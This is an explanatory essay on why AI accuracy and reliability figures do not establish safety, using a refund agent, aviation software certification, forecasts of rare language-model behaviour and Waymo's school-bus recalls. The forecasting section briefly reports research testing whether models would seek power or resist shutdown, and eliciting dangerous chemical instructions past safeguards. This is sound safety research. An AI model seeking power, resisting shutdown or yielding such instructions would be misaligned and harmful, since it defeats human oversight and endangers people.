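# Why AI reliability is easier to measure than AI safety, and what a usable safety measure would need

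## What reliability and safety each measure

Engineers assess reliability and safety in machines, software and, increasingly, systems built on artificial intelligence (AI). *Reliability* is how consistently a system or component does what its specification requires, under stated conditions and over a stated time or number of uses. *Safety* is freedom from unacceptable losses when the whole system operates in its real setting. The difference matters for AI because the figures that are easiest to compute for a model concern reliability, while people deciding whether to use the model usually want to know about safety.

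Suppose a retailer connects a language model to its order records and payment system so it can answer complaints and issue refunds on its own. Engineers call a model that acts through tools like this an agent. Before launch, the retailer runs the agent on 1,000 past requests, each with a known right decision. The agent gets 970 right, so its *accuracy*, the share of test items it gets right, is 97%, and its *error rate* is the remaining 3%. The retailer then rewrites the requests with slang and typing errors, and the agent still gets 950 right. This second test measures an aspect of *robustness*, which is how well performance holds when inputs or conditions change in stated ways. Finally, the retailer submits each original request ten times. The agent makes the right decision all ten times on 940 of them, which is evidence of reliability.

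None of these figures shows how much money the retailer could lose. If all 30 errors are wrongful refusals of a $20 refund, customers are denied $600 in total, and most can complain again and get it back. Another agent could also make 30 errors, of which 28 are the same $20 refusals and two are $5,000 payments to people with no claim. Its accuracy would also be 97%, because accuracy gives every error the same weight, but its errors would total $10,560. A *loss* is an outcome to be avoided, such as injury, death, destroyed data or money wrongly paid, and *severity* is how bad a loss is on a stated scale, here dollars.

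Besides severity, the harm an agent does depends on *exposure*, which is how often the situation in which harm is possible arises in real use. Say the test contained 20 requests for $5,000, so that the costlier agent wrongly paid one in ten of them. In a shop where one request in 10,000 is that large, it would pay out about $50 in error per thousand requests. At a wholesaler where one request in five is that large, the same agent would pay out about $100,000 in error per thousand requests. *Risk* combines the possible losses with how likely and how severe each one is.

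The worst request may also be one that no test contained. A customer might find a wording that makes the agent pay twice, and post it on a forum. *Scenario coverage* is how much of what a system will meet in use its tests represent, and a file of past requests gives poor coverage of tricks nobody has tried yet. The retailer can still protect itself without changing the model by having a clerk check every refund above $500 before it goes out. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to a loss if conditions around it are bad enough. Here, the hazard was a large payment going out unchecked. The clerk removes most of that hazard, if the clerk really does check, while the agent's error rate stays at 3%. Whether an assessment registers the improvement depends on its *system boundary*, which defines what is being assessed: the model alone, or also its tools, users, operators and surroundings.

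### Reliable but unsafe, safe but unreliable

The engineer Nancy Leveson has argued since the 1990s that people confuse reliability with safety, and that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) supports the claim that it is not sufficient with an accident at a chemical plant in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor and cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control where it was. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It happened to have just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water flow stayed too low. The reaction overheated, the relief valve opened, and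 the chemicals escaped into the air.

No component failed. An inspector testing the computer against its requirements would have passed it, and a more reliable computer would have produced the same discharge. The mistake was in the requirement, which made sense for most faults but was dangerous in the minutes after a dose of catalyst.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives AI weather forecasts in aviation as an example of why reliability is not necessary for safety. The forecasts are sometimes wrong, and the errors can be costly. But real-time measurements correct them, and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather, so a forecast error does not normally endanger the aircraft.

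A safe system with an unreliable part still needs other parts, in this case the instruments and the pilots, to catch that part's errors reliably. They have to catch the errors that could do harm, and identifying those errors requires first working out how an accident would happen. So Leveson's claim holds for any given component, but it does not mean that a system could be safe with nothing dependable in it.

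Making a system more reliable can make it less safe. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook on building products with machine learning, borrows Leveson's example of a pressure tank full of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be higher and the explosion more violent. A valve that releases gas when the pressure climbs makes the installation safer, even with thinner, less reliable walls. A retailer that spent its whole budget on raising the refund agent's accuracy from 97% to 98%, and never added the $500 hold, would be like an engineer who thickened the walls instead of installing the valve.

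### Component and system

Reliability is relative to a specification, and a single component can have one, so a laboratory can test a component by itself. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) uses the example of a valve. An engineer who examines only the valve can judge its reliability, but not whether the plant is acceptably safe. The plant's safety depends on how the valve's behaviour relates to the other parts and often to what is outside the plant, so the same valve may be harmless in one plant and dangerous in another.

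Dobbe applies this to AI. He criticizes the International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote ahead of a summit in Paris in February 2025. Its glossary defines a system as one or more models combined with other components such as user interfaces or content filters, which leaves out the user, and it defines safety mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. On Dobbe's reading, the technical methods in the report make a model's outputs more reliable, in the hope that reliability is a good *proxy*, or stand-in, for safety. He grants that it was a fair proxy when most accidents came from broken parts. His counterexample is that more accurate face recognition is more useful to someone who wants to single out a group of people for mistreatment.

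*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), whose title refers to a common measure of model performance, argues that robustness to altered inputs and scores on benchmarks, the field's standard test sets, are properties of a component. This is true of benchmark scores even when the benchmark has "fairness", "alignment" or "safety" in its name. According to the paper, responsible design needs such properties, but they do not establish safety on their own.

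Robustness shows why. As the chapter *Safety* sets it out, a model f is robust around an input x if every nearby input x′ gets the same answer:

d(x, x′) < ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x′)

Here d is some measure of the distance between two inputs, and ε is the largest distance that counts as near. For a model that reads traffic signs, d might cover changes such as fog, rain on the lens or a tilted sign. Someone has to choose which changes to cover, a difficulty the chapter sums up as "Robust against what?" No useful model passes for every input, because any model that sorts inputs into classes has some inputs right next to the border between two classes. Even if a model reads a stop sign correctly in every kind of fog, the car might not brake in time.

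The refund example suggests that the system boundary should include whatever can turn a wrong output into a loss and whatever can stop it. Kroll and colleagues draw the boundary wider, counting data pipelines, interfaces, procurement, review procedures, staff incentives and political-economic forces as part of an "AI system". That is a defensible list of where accidents come from, but nobody could finish a safety assessment that covered all of it. Dobbe shows that a model cannot be certified as safe apart from a setting, but a general-purpose model could still operate safely in a particular one, so his conclusion that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron goes further than his argument. Some outputs, such as working instructions for a weapon, would also be dangerous in so many hands that we can learn something about safety by testing the model alone.

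### The reliability engineers' case

Engineers trained in the reliability tradition see reliability and safety as much closer together. In *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024) propose managing AI with the tools used for complex machinery. The basic tool is the reliability function, R(t) = P(T > t), the probability that the time T until failure is longer than t. Mean time between failures is the average time from one failure to the next in a repairable system. The probability of failure on demand is the number of failed demands divided by all demands, which for the refund agent is 30/1,000, or 0.03. For an entire AI system, they multiply the reliabilities of its data, model, computing infrastructure, software and people, so five parts at 0.99 each give about 0.95.

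The multiplication assumes that the parts fail independently, as the paper acknowledges. It also doesn't account for parts that each work but combine badly. In the English reactor, every part worked on the day of the accident, so each factor was 1 and their product was also 1.

A reliability figure depends heavily on what counts as a failure. Mishra and colleagues count any deviation from expected performance. Applying the method to OpenAI's public status page for May to October 2024, they find 91 failure events. Seventeen of these involved ChatGPT's software, about one every ten days. The most common cause among the 17 was excess demand, and another was a badly configured captcha. This count is useful to anyone who needs the service to be up, but it would miss harmful advice given to a user while the service ran normally. It would also count an outage of the refund agent as a failure, even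 though the agent cannot pay the wrong person while it is down.

The approach is much stronger when the engineer counts only the failures that can lead to a loss. A rate of dangerous failures, per thousand requests or per thousand hours, is a safety measure. Dulac and colleagues, who share Leveson's general view, accept something close to this when they write that the proper way to compare organisations on safety is by accident rates for a particular activity over a common operating time. Commercial aviation does something similar. As Leveson describes it, manufacturers first identify the hazards and trace each one to components of the aircraft. They then set a reliability target for every component so that the whole aircraft meets the failure rate required by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The reliability figures are informative about safety because the manufacturers worked out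 beforehand which failures matter.

So the engineer has to know which failures are dangerous. Mishra and colleagues reproduce a table, adapted from a catalogue of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that lists the false acceptance rate as a safety metric. This rate is how often a system accepts something it should have rejected. It is a sensible metric for the refund agent, because false acceptances cost money. For a fire alarm, the dangerous error is a false rejection, which means dismissing the signs of a real fire. The metric's *construct validity*, or whether it measures what it is meant to measure, therefore depends on the use.

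The engineer also has to know the setting. Leveson's example is the bird strike, which is far more likely to cause an accident at Midway Island than at most other places, so a general probability misleads anyone flying there. And the setting has to hold still for long enough. She attributes much of aviation's success to designs that change slowly, and notes that accident rates rose on aircraft with fly-by-wire controls and glass cockpits, where pilots began making different kinds of errors. AI products change much faster. Mishra and colleagues call them "better than new" repairable systems, because developers keep replacing each version with one meant to outperform it, which means that a failure record may describe a version no longer in use. (Very rare failures bring a further difficulty, that of testing for long enough to see any.)

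*Ensuring AI's trustworthiness*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site in favour of reliability engineering, sets a similar condition. It argues that mean times to failure can give early warning if someone has defined the incidents and data on them exist. It adds that reliability engineering is "not a cure-all" for AI safety. The two camps have little left to disagree about when those conditions are met, but it is unclear whether anyone has met them for most uses of AI today.

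### What makes a number easy to adopt

Accuracy is easy to adopt for reasons that have little to do with its importance. Each test item has a clear right answer, and the test is fixed, so anyone can run it again. Results arrive within hours or days, and a table can show two models' results on the same test side by side. Developers can also combine several such results into one number, called an *aggregate score*. The chapter *Safety* suggests that robustness may be popular among researchers because it is similarly convenient, since they can state it formally and test models against it.

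Only some questions about safety have a clear right answer. Everyone at the retailer would agree that $5,000 paid to a fraudster is a loss, but how many such losses a year are acceptable is a judgement. Dulac and colleagues hold that engineers can inform such judgements but cannot settle them.

A fixed test mostly can't measure AI safety, because the setting in which a system is used is part of what is being assessed. If a test holds the setting constant, its results apply only to that setting.

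Safety is also hard to measure quickly. *Lagging indicators* count harm after an accident, which is too late for the people harmed. *Leading indicators* are signs, before any accident, that a safeguard is weakening, such as clerks starting to approve held refunds after two seconds' thought. But they help only if the retailer has correctly identified the safeguard that matters.

Systems can still be compared when they do the same job in the same setting. Two refund agents in the same shop, with the same customers and clerks, can be ranked by money wrongly paid per thousand requests, but a refund agent can't be ranked against a medical chatbot this way.

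Safety engineers have long worked without reducing safety to a single number. The chapter *Safety* notes that rough classes such as "unlikely" and "very severe" are usually enough to decide which hazards to deal with first. Engineers often write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators can ask for a similar mix of evidence. For new medical devices that use machine learning, the chapter says, the US Food and Drug Administration wants an offline evaluation of the model's reliability (which is where its accuracy score belongs), a clinical trial of the entire product, and evidence that the manufacturer followed sound engineering practice.

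## Aircraft software: why testing alone cannot show that failures are very rare

A manufacturer can measure safety by the rate of dangerous failures only if it observes the system long enough to see how often they happen. For an airliner's worst failures, this would take too long to do before the aircraft enters service. Regulators in the United States and Europe want every catastrophic *failure condition* to be "extremely improbable", which means a probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever faults cause it.

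The number goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They estimated that a tenth of these came from the design of the aircraft's systems, which gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such accidents together. Adding up every hazard would have been impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. The target therefore applies to one failure condition and not to the whole aircraft. Less severe conditions have looser limits:

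| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

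Engineers then work backwards from each condition to the systems that could cause it. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent units to fail during the same one-hour flight. Each unit can then fail as often as once in about 30,000 hours, because the two probabilities multiply to about 10⁻⁹.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at a failure rate of one in a billion, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Each aircraft is also likely to have many systems this critical.

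### The rule of three

Software doesn't wear out. It gives a wrong answer whenever it meets an input that exposes a fault, so the randomness comes from the inputs. Let p be the probability of a failure in any one hour. The probability of n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is 5% and the engineer sees no failures, she can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than p. So she needs

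(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in a billion hours, n is about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years on one unit. A thousand units running day and night would need 340 years.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion in 1993 with a slightly different test, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that if a system has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would expect to wait 10 billion hours for its first failure. That is more than a million years with one unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running at once. They add that the cost of such systems rarely allows testing on more than ten units.

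Littlewood and Strigini prefer to calculate how confident an observer should be in the software after the test. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, they find that the probability of it running for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. An observer can conclude from a 1,000-hour test that the software will probably last a million hours only if they more or less believed it before the test.

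The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent, the test matches real use and the software stays the same. A thousand flights along one calm route are less informative than a thousand varied ones. Littlewood and Strigini note that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to convert one site's figure into the other's. Changing the software is also a problem, because a repair can introduce a fault worse than the old one. Someone also has to recognise each failure, which is hard when the right output is in doubt.

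Estimating accuracy takes far fewer tests. To measure an accuracy of around 90% to within two percentage points at 95% confidence, a tester needs 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02², or about 860 questions. If the tester found no dangerous failures in those questions, the dangerous failure rate could still be as high as one in 290 at the same confidence level.

### Shorter routes

Engineers have tried to avoid the wait by recording how a program improves as they remove its bugs and extrapolating. Butler and Finelli applied this method to a program whose failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six recorded stages of debugging. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures get fixed early, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data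 on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Testing can show that failures are very rare when software seldom has to act. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a system that receives one input a day, and that engineers can test in a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing. This exception does not cover flight-control software, which takes in ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case, and that a manufacturer who only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the 1993 papers, which deny only that testing can demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

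### When backups fail together

Just as two units that each fail once in 30,000 hours can meet the target together, several versions of a program might together be reliable enough. Separate teams write the versions from one specification, and a voting device outputs the majority result. With three versions, the system fails when at least two are wrong at once. If each is wrong with probability p on a given run, independently of the others, this happens with probability about 3p². For p = 10⁻⁶, that is 3 × 10⁻¹² per run. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one run per second, the system would fail at a rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour, using components that a laboratory could feasibly test.

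The calculation holds only if the versions fail independently. Otherwise, the probability of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption by collecting 27 versions of one program and running them on a million inputs. The average version failed on 0.07% of inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence predicted.

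Separately written versions of a program often fail on the same inputs, partly because different programmers make similar mistakes and partly because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose one input in a thousand is hard, and each of two versions fails on a random half of the hard inputs and never on the rest. Each version has a failure rate of 0.05%, so if their failures were independent, both would fail on one input in 4 million. Instead, both fail on about a quarter of the hard inputs, or one input in 4,000, which is a thousand times as often. A retailer that used a second language model to check its refund agent would have the same problem if both models tended to make errors on the same requests.

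Using several versions still helps. Littlewood and Strigini accept that experiments showed a gain over single versions, though a much smaller one than independence would imply. But it is hard to know how large the gain is in a given system. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the failures were independent, the versions would fail together at a rate of around 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the true joint rate were 10⁻⁷, however, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

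### What aviation does instead

The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, so manufacturers may rely on *development assurance*, a process in which they write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous the process must be.

When Littlewood and Strigini wrote, DO-178, the standard for airliner software, set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors. Its drafters had concluded that the available methods "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed" at the level required. Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting an inadequate method because no one could prove that the rate had been met. They calculate that if a development method has succeeded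 in all ten of its projects, an observer with no prior opinion can be only 11/12 confident that the next project will succeed. *Design for Validation* reports that the head of avionics at the British authority that certified the Airbus A320 conceded that the authority could not fully verify the aircraft's software.

Aviation does not rely on the software process alone. The FAA also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, however unlikely it is. If a manufacturer claims that two failures are independent, its engineers have to look for shared causes, including errors in the specification, faulty maintenance, fire, bird strikes and equipment installed too close together. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can happen.

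Service history is the best argument against the sceptics. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era numbers because aircraft designed under them and the other rules have remained acceptably safe in use. This record is strong evidence for the approach as a whole, but it takes a great deal of flying to accumulate, and it applies to a new product only to the extent that the product resembles the old ones.

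Littlewood and Strigini suggest avoiding the need for such reliable software. They cite guidelines for the British nuclear industry under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Any further reliability had to come from separate safety mechanisms. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands would support a claim that the software fails no more than once in 10,000. The retailer's $500 hold similarly makes the company less dependent on its agent having a very low error rate.

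Machine learning makes the process route harder to follow. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), nobody knows how to write a precise requirement for recognising a car in an image. The training data serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete. Mathematical proofs of robustness cover only narrow kinds of change and do not scale to large networks. Engineers therefore have to rely on testing to verify machine-learned components, even though testing alone cannot show that failures are very rare.

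### Miles and prompts

The rule of three works for any kind of trial, including miles driven. RAND, a US research organisation, calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death just to show that their fatality rate was no worse than that of human drivers. Three divided by 275 million is about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate on American roads at the time. If one person died during the test, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Few companies apart from Waymo, which runs a large robotaxi fleet, can hope to drive that far.

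For a language model, a trial is a prompt. If a developer tries 10,000 prompts and sees no dangerous answers, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, there could be anywhere from zero to 300,000 dangerous answers daily. Lowering that upper limit to one a day would take 3 billion prompts without a dangerous answer.

Test prompts cost much less to run than flight hours, and a developer can run thousands at once. But someone has to judge the answers, and prompts written from a single template are not really independent trials. The prompts also have to resemble what users will type, including users trying to get around the model's safeguards. A new version of the model may need a new test.

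### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI company Anthropic, get more information out of each prompt by using the fact that a model's answers vary. A prompt that the model refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The researchers call the probability that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Unlike a single answer, it shows how close a prompt came to causing a failure.

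Small probabilities add up. If the i-th of n queries has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

A million queries with a one-in-a-million chance each give a 63% chance of at least one.

To forecast the worst queries in a large deployment, the researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in a small test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores the fraction S(ψ) of queries scoring above ψ should follow

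log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line. They estimate a and b from the ten points, then extend the line to the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed.

They tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, generating 100,000 queries for each. Forecasts for the riskiest query came within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, its average error in the probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve method.

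This improves on counting failures because the developer gets a warning before any failure has occurred. But most of the misuse experiments measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword as a proxy for useful instructions. The largest deployments in the study were about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion queries is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues also assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries, though they acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

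Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain that it works only if the line stays straight beyond the test data and the test includes the kinds of prompt that turn out worst. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably include no dangerous prompts, while a deployment of ten billion will include about a hundred. A forecast based only on common prompts cannot predict what happens on rare ones if the two have little in common. Butler and Finelli had warned about the same kind of extrapolation.

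Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the worst scores in a large set follow the line drawn from a small set. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game in which a language model had to keep a password secret and a grid with rare traps.

Other researchers make failures more common, then adjust their estimates to account for it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses altered, less safe copies of a model to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a given prompt. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answer. Each estimate applies to only one prompt, so a developer would still need to know which prompts users will send.

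In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be treated as six successive one-in-ten events. Their program finds the prompts with the most extreme responses, generates similar prompts, keeps the most extreme of those, and repeats. It can estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive responses with as few as 200 evaluations. However, the program creates its prompts by converting random numbers into words, and the estimates change substantially when the conversion changes. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe their figures as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour. They report that OpenAI's deployment simulation uses realistic conversations,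 but its estimates lose precision when failures become rare enough.

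## Waymo: a low crash rate and repeated failures at school buses

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has driven far enough to measure many kinds of crash directly, without forecasting from small tests. On its safety page, it reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that its cars crash far less often than human drivers do in the same places. Yet its cars have repeatedly driven past school buses stopped for children, and none of those incidents raised the crash rate.

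| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo car | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |

Waymo estimates that average human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. Waymo's cars had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 86% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. Nearly half of the overall reduction came at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes, compared with the 404 expected of human drivers. The reduction was smallest in rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with an expected 169.

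Waymo gives a 95% confidence interval for each rate. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo's cars had only about three such crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%. Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumed no deaths, but Waymo's cars have been in two fatal crashes.

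### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo calculates a crash rate for human drivers from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. Its analysts include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars used, leaving out freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because the average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles. If two drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. The rate per driver is the one to compare with a robotaxi's record.

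The analysts then give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes. They also raise the injury rate for human drivers, because the US road-safety regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. They don't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or for crashes where an airbag deploys, which probably favours the human drivers.

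The 32% correction accounts for little of the result. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be around 74%. Location makes a bigger difference. Waymo's injury crash rate is similar in Los Angeles (0.86) and San Francisco (0.67), but the human rates are 2.49 and 6.71, so the reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco.

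### Objections to the comparison

Zipper (2026) answered in Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* that we don't know. He quoted Henry Liu, who studies automated driving at the University of Michigan, as saying he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that Waymo's cars put people in harm's way 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures. Waymo points out that anyone can download its mileage and crash list and check the results.

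*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (July 2026), an independent analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies must report even minor bumps, which human drivers rarely do, so IIHS read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. For all these crashes, Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

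The study also helps explain the rear-end crashes. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, but other vehicles hit them from behind only 40% less often.

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types across companies, which can be done without mileage data but doesn't show how often each company's vehicles crash per mile.

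Another objection is that the human benchmark is too easy because it includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo answers that it wants to know how its cars change existing traffic, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober drivers cover. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 86% fewer claims for property damage and 90% fewer for bodily injury than recent models driven by people. That comparison addresses the objection that Waymo's cars are newer, but not the one about drunk, tired or distracted drivers.

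Two New York groups, Open Plans and the Sam Schwartz Transportation Program, compared Waymo with professional drivers and reported that it had a significantly higher rate of crashes causing death or serious injury than New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*, an article sympathetic to robotaxis, shows that the claim rests on only three such crashes in 220 million miles for Waymo and 16 in 1.75 billion miles for New York's fleet. The 95% intervals, in crashes per million miles, are 0.003 to 0.040 for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for New York, so either could have the lower true rate. For injuries of any severity, Waymo's rate was 0.71 per million miles and New York's was 2.15.

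The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on city streets is therefore strong. But Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that a study of collisions leaves out cars that pass school buses or block emergency vehicles.

### The school bus investigations

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop sign when children get on or off, and drivers must stop because a child may be about to cross the road. In September 2025, a television station in Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October.

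NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a Waymo car that approached a school bus from a side street and stopped. The car then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and down the other side past the stop sign. The form recorded one incident, no crashes and no injuries. But Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

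Atlanta's schools reported six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Austin's school district documented 19 since the start of its school year. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) describes one of the Austin cases, in which a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

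According to Waymo's recall documents, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the company had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car that had stopped for a school bus could therefore calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. As in the English chemical plant, the software followed a requirement that made sense in most situations but was dangerous in this one.

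The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., but Waymo declined. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to KSAT that software updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). He also cited Waymo's record of "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians". On 10 December, Waymo notified NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of the update it had already installed.

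Austin's schools counted at least five more incidents after Waymo first assured them of a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, and recorded another in early December.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a stopped school bus on a four-lane street in Austin. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan who helps cars in unusual situations. The question was whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out.

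Testers who examined only the driving software would have missed this failure. The car stopped in the right place and sent the right question to the human assistant, but the assistant, whose job was to catch errors, made the mistake. A software update that made the car more likely to stop would not have prevented this unless it also changed how the car used the assistant's answer. The retailer in the refund example would face the same problem if its clerk approved a $5,000 payment without checking it.

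Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Peña may be right that human drivers do worse. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of this incident and is investigating others, including one involving a bus on a special-needs route two days later.

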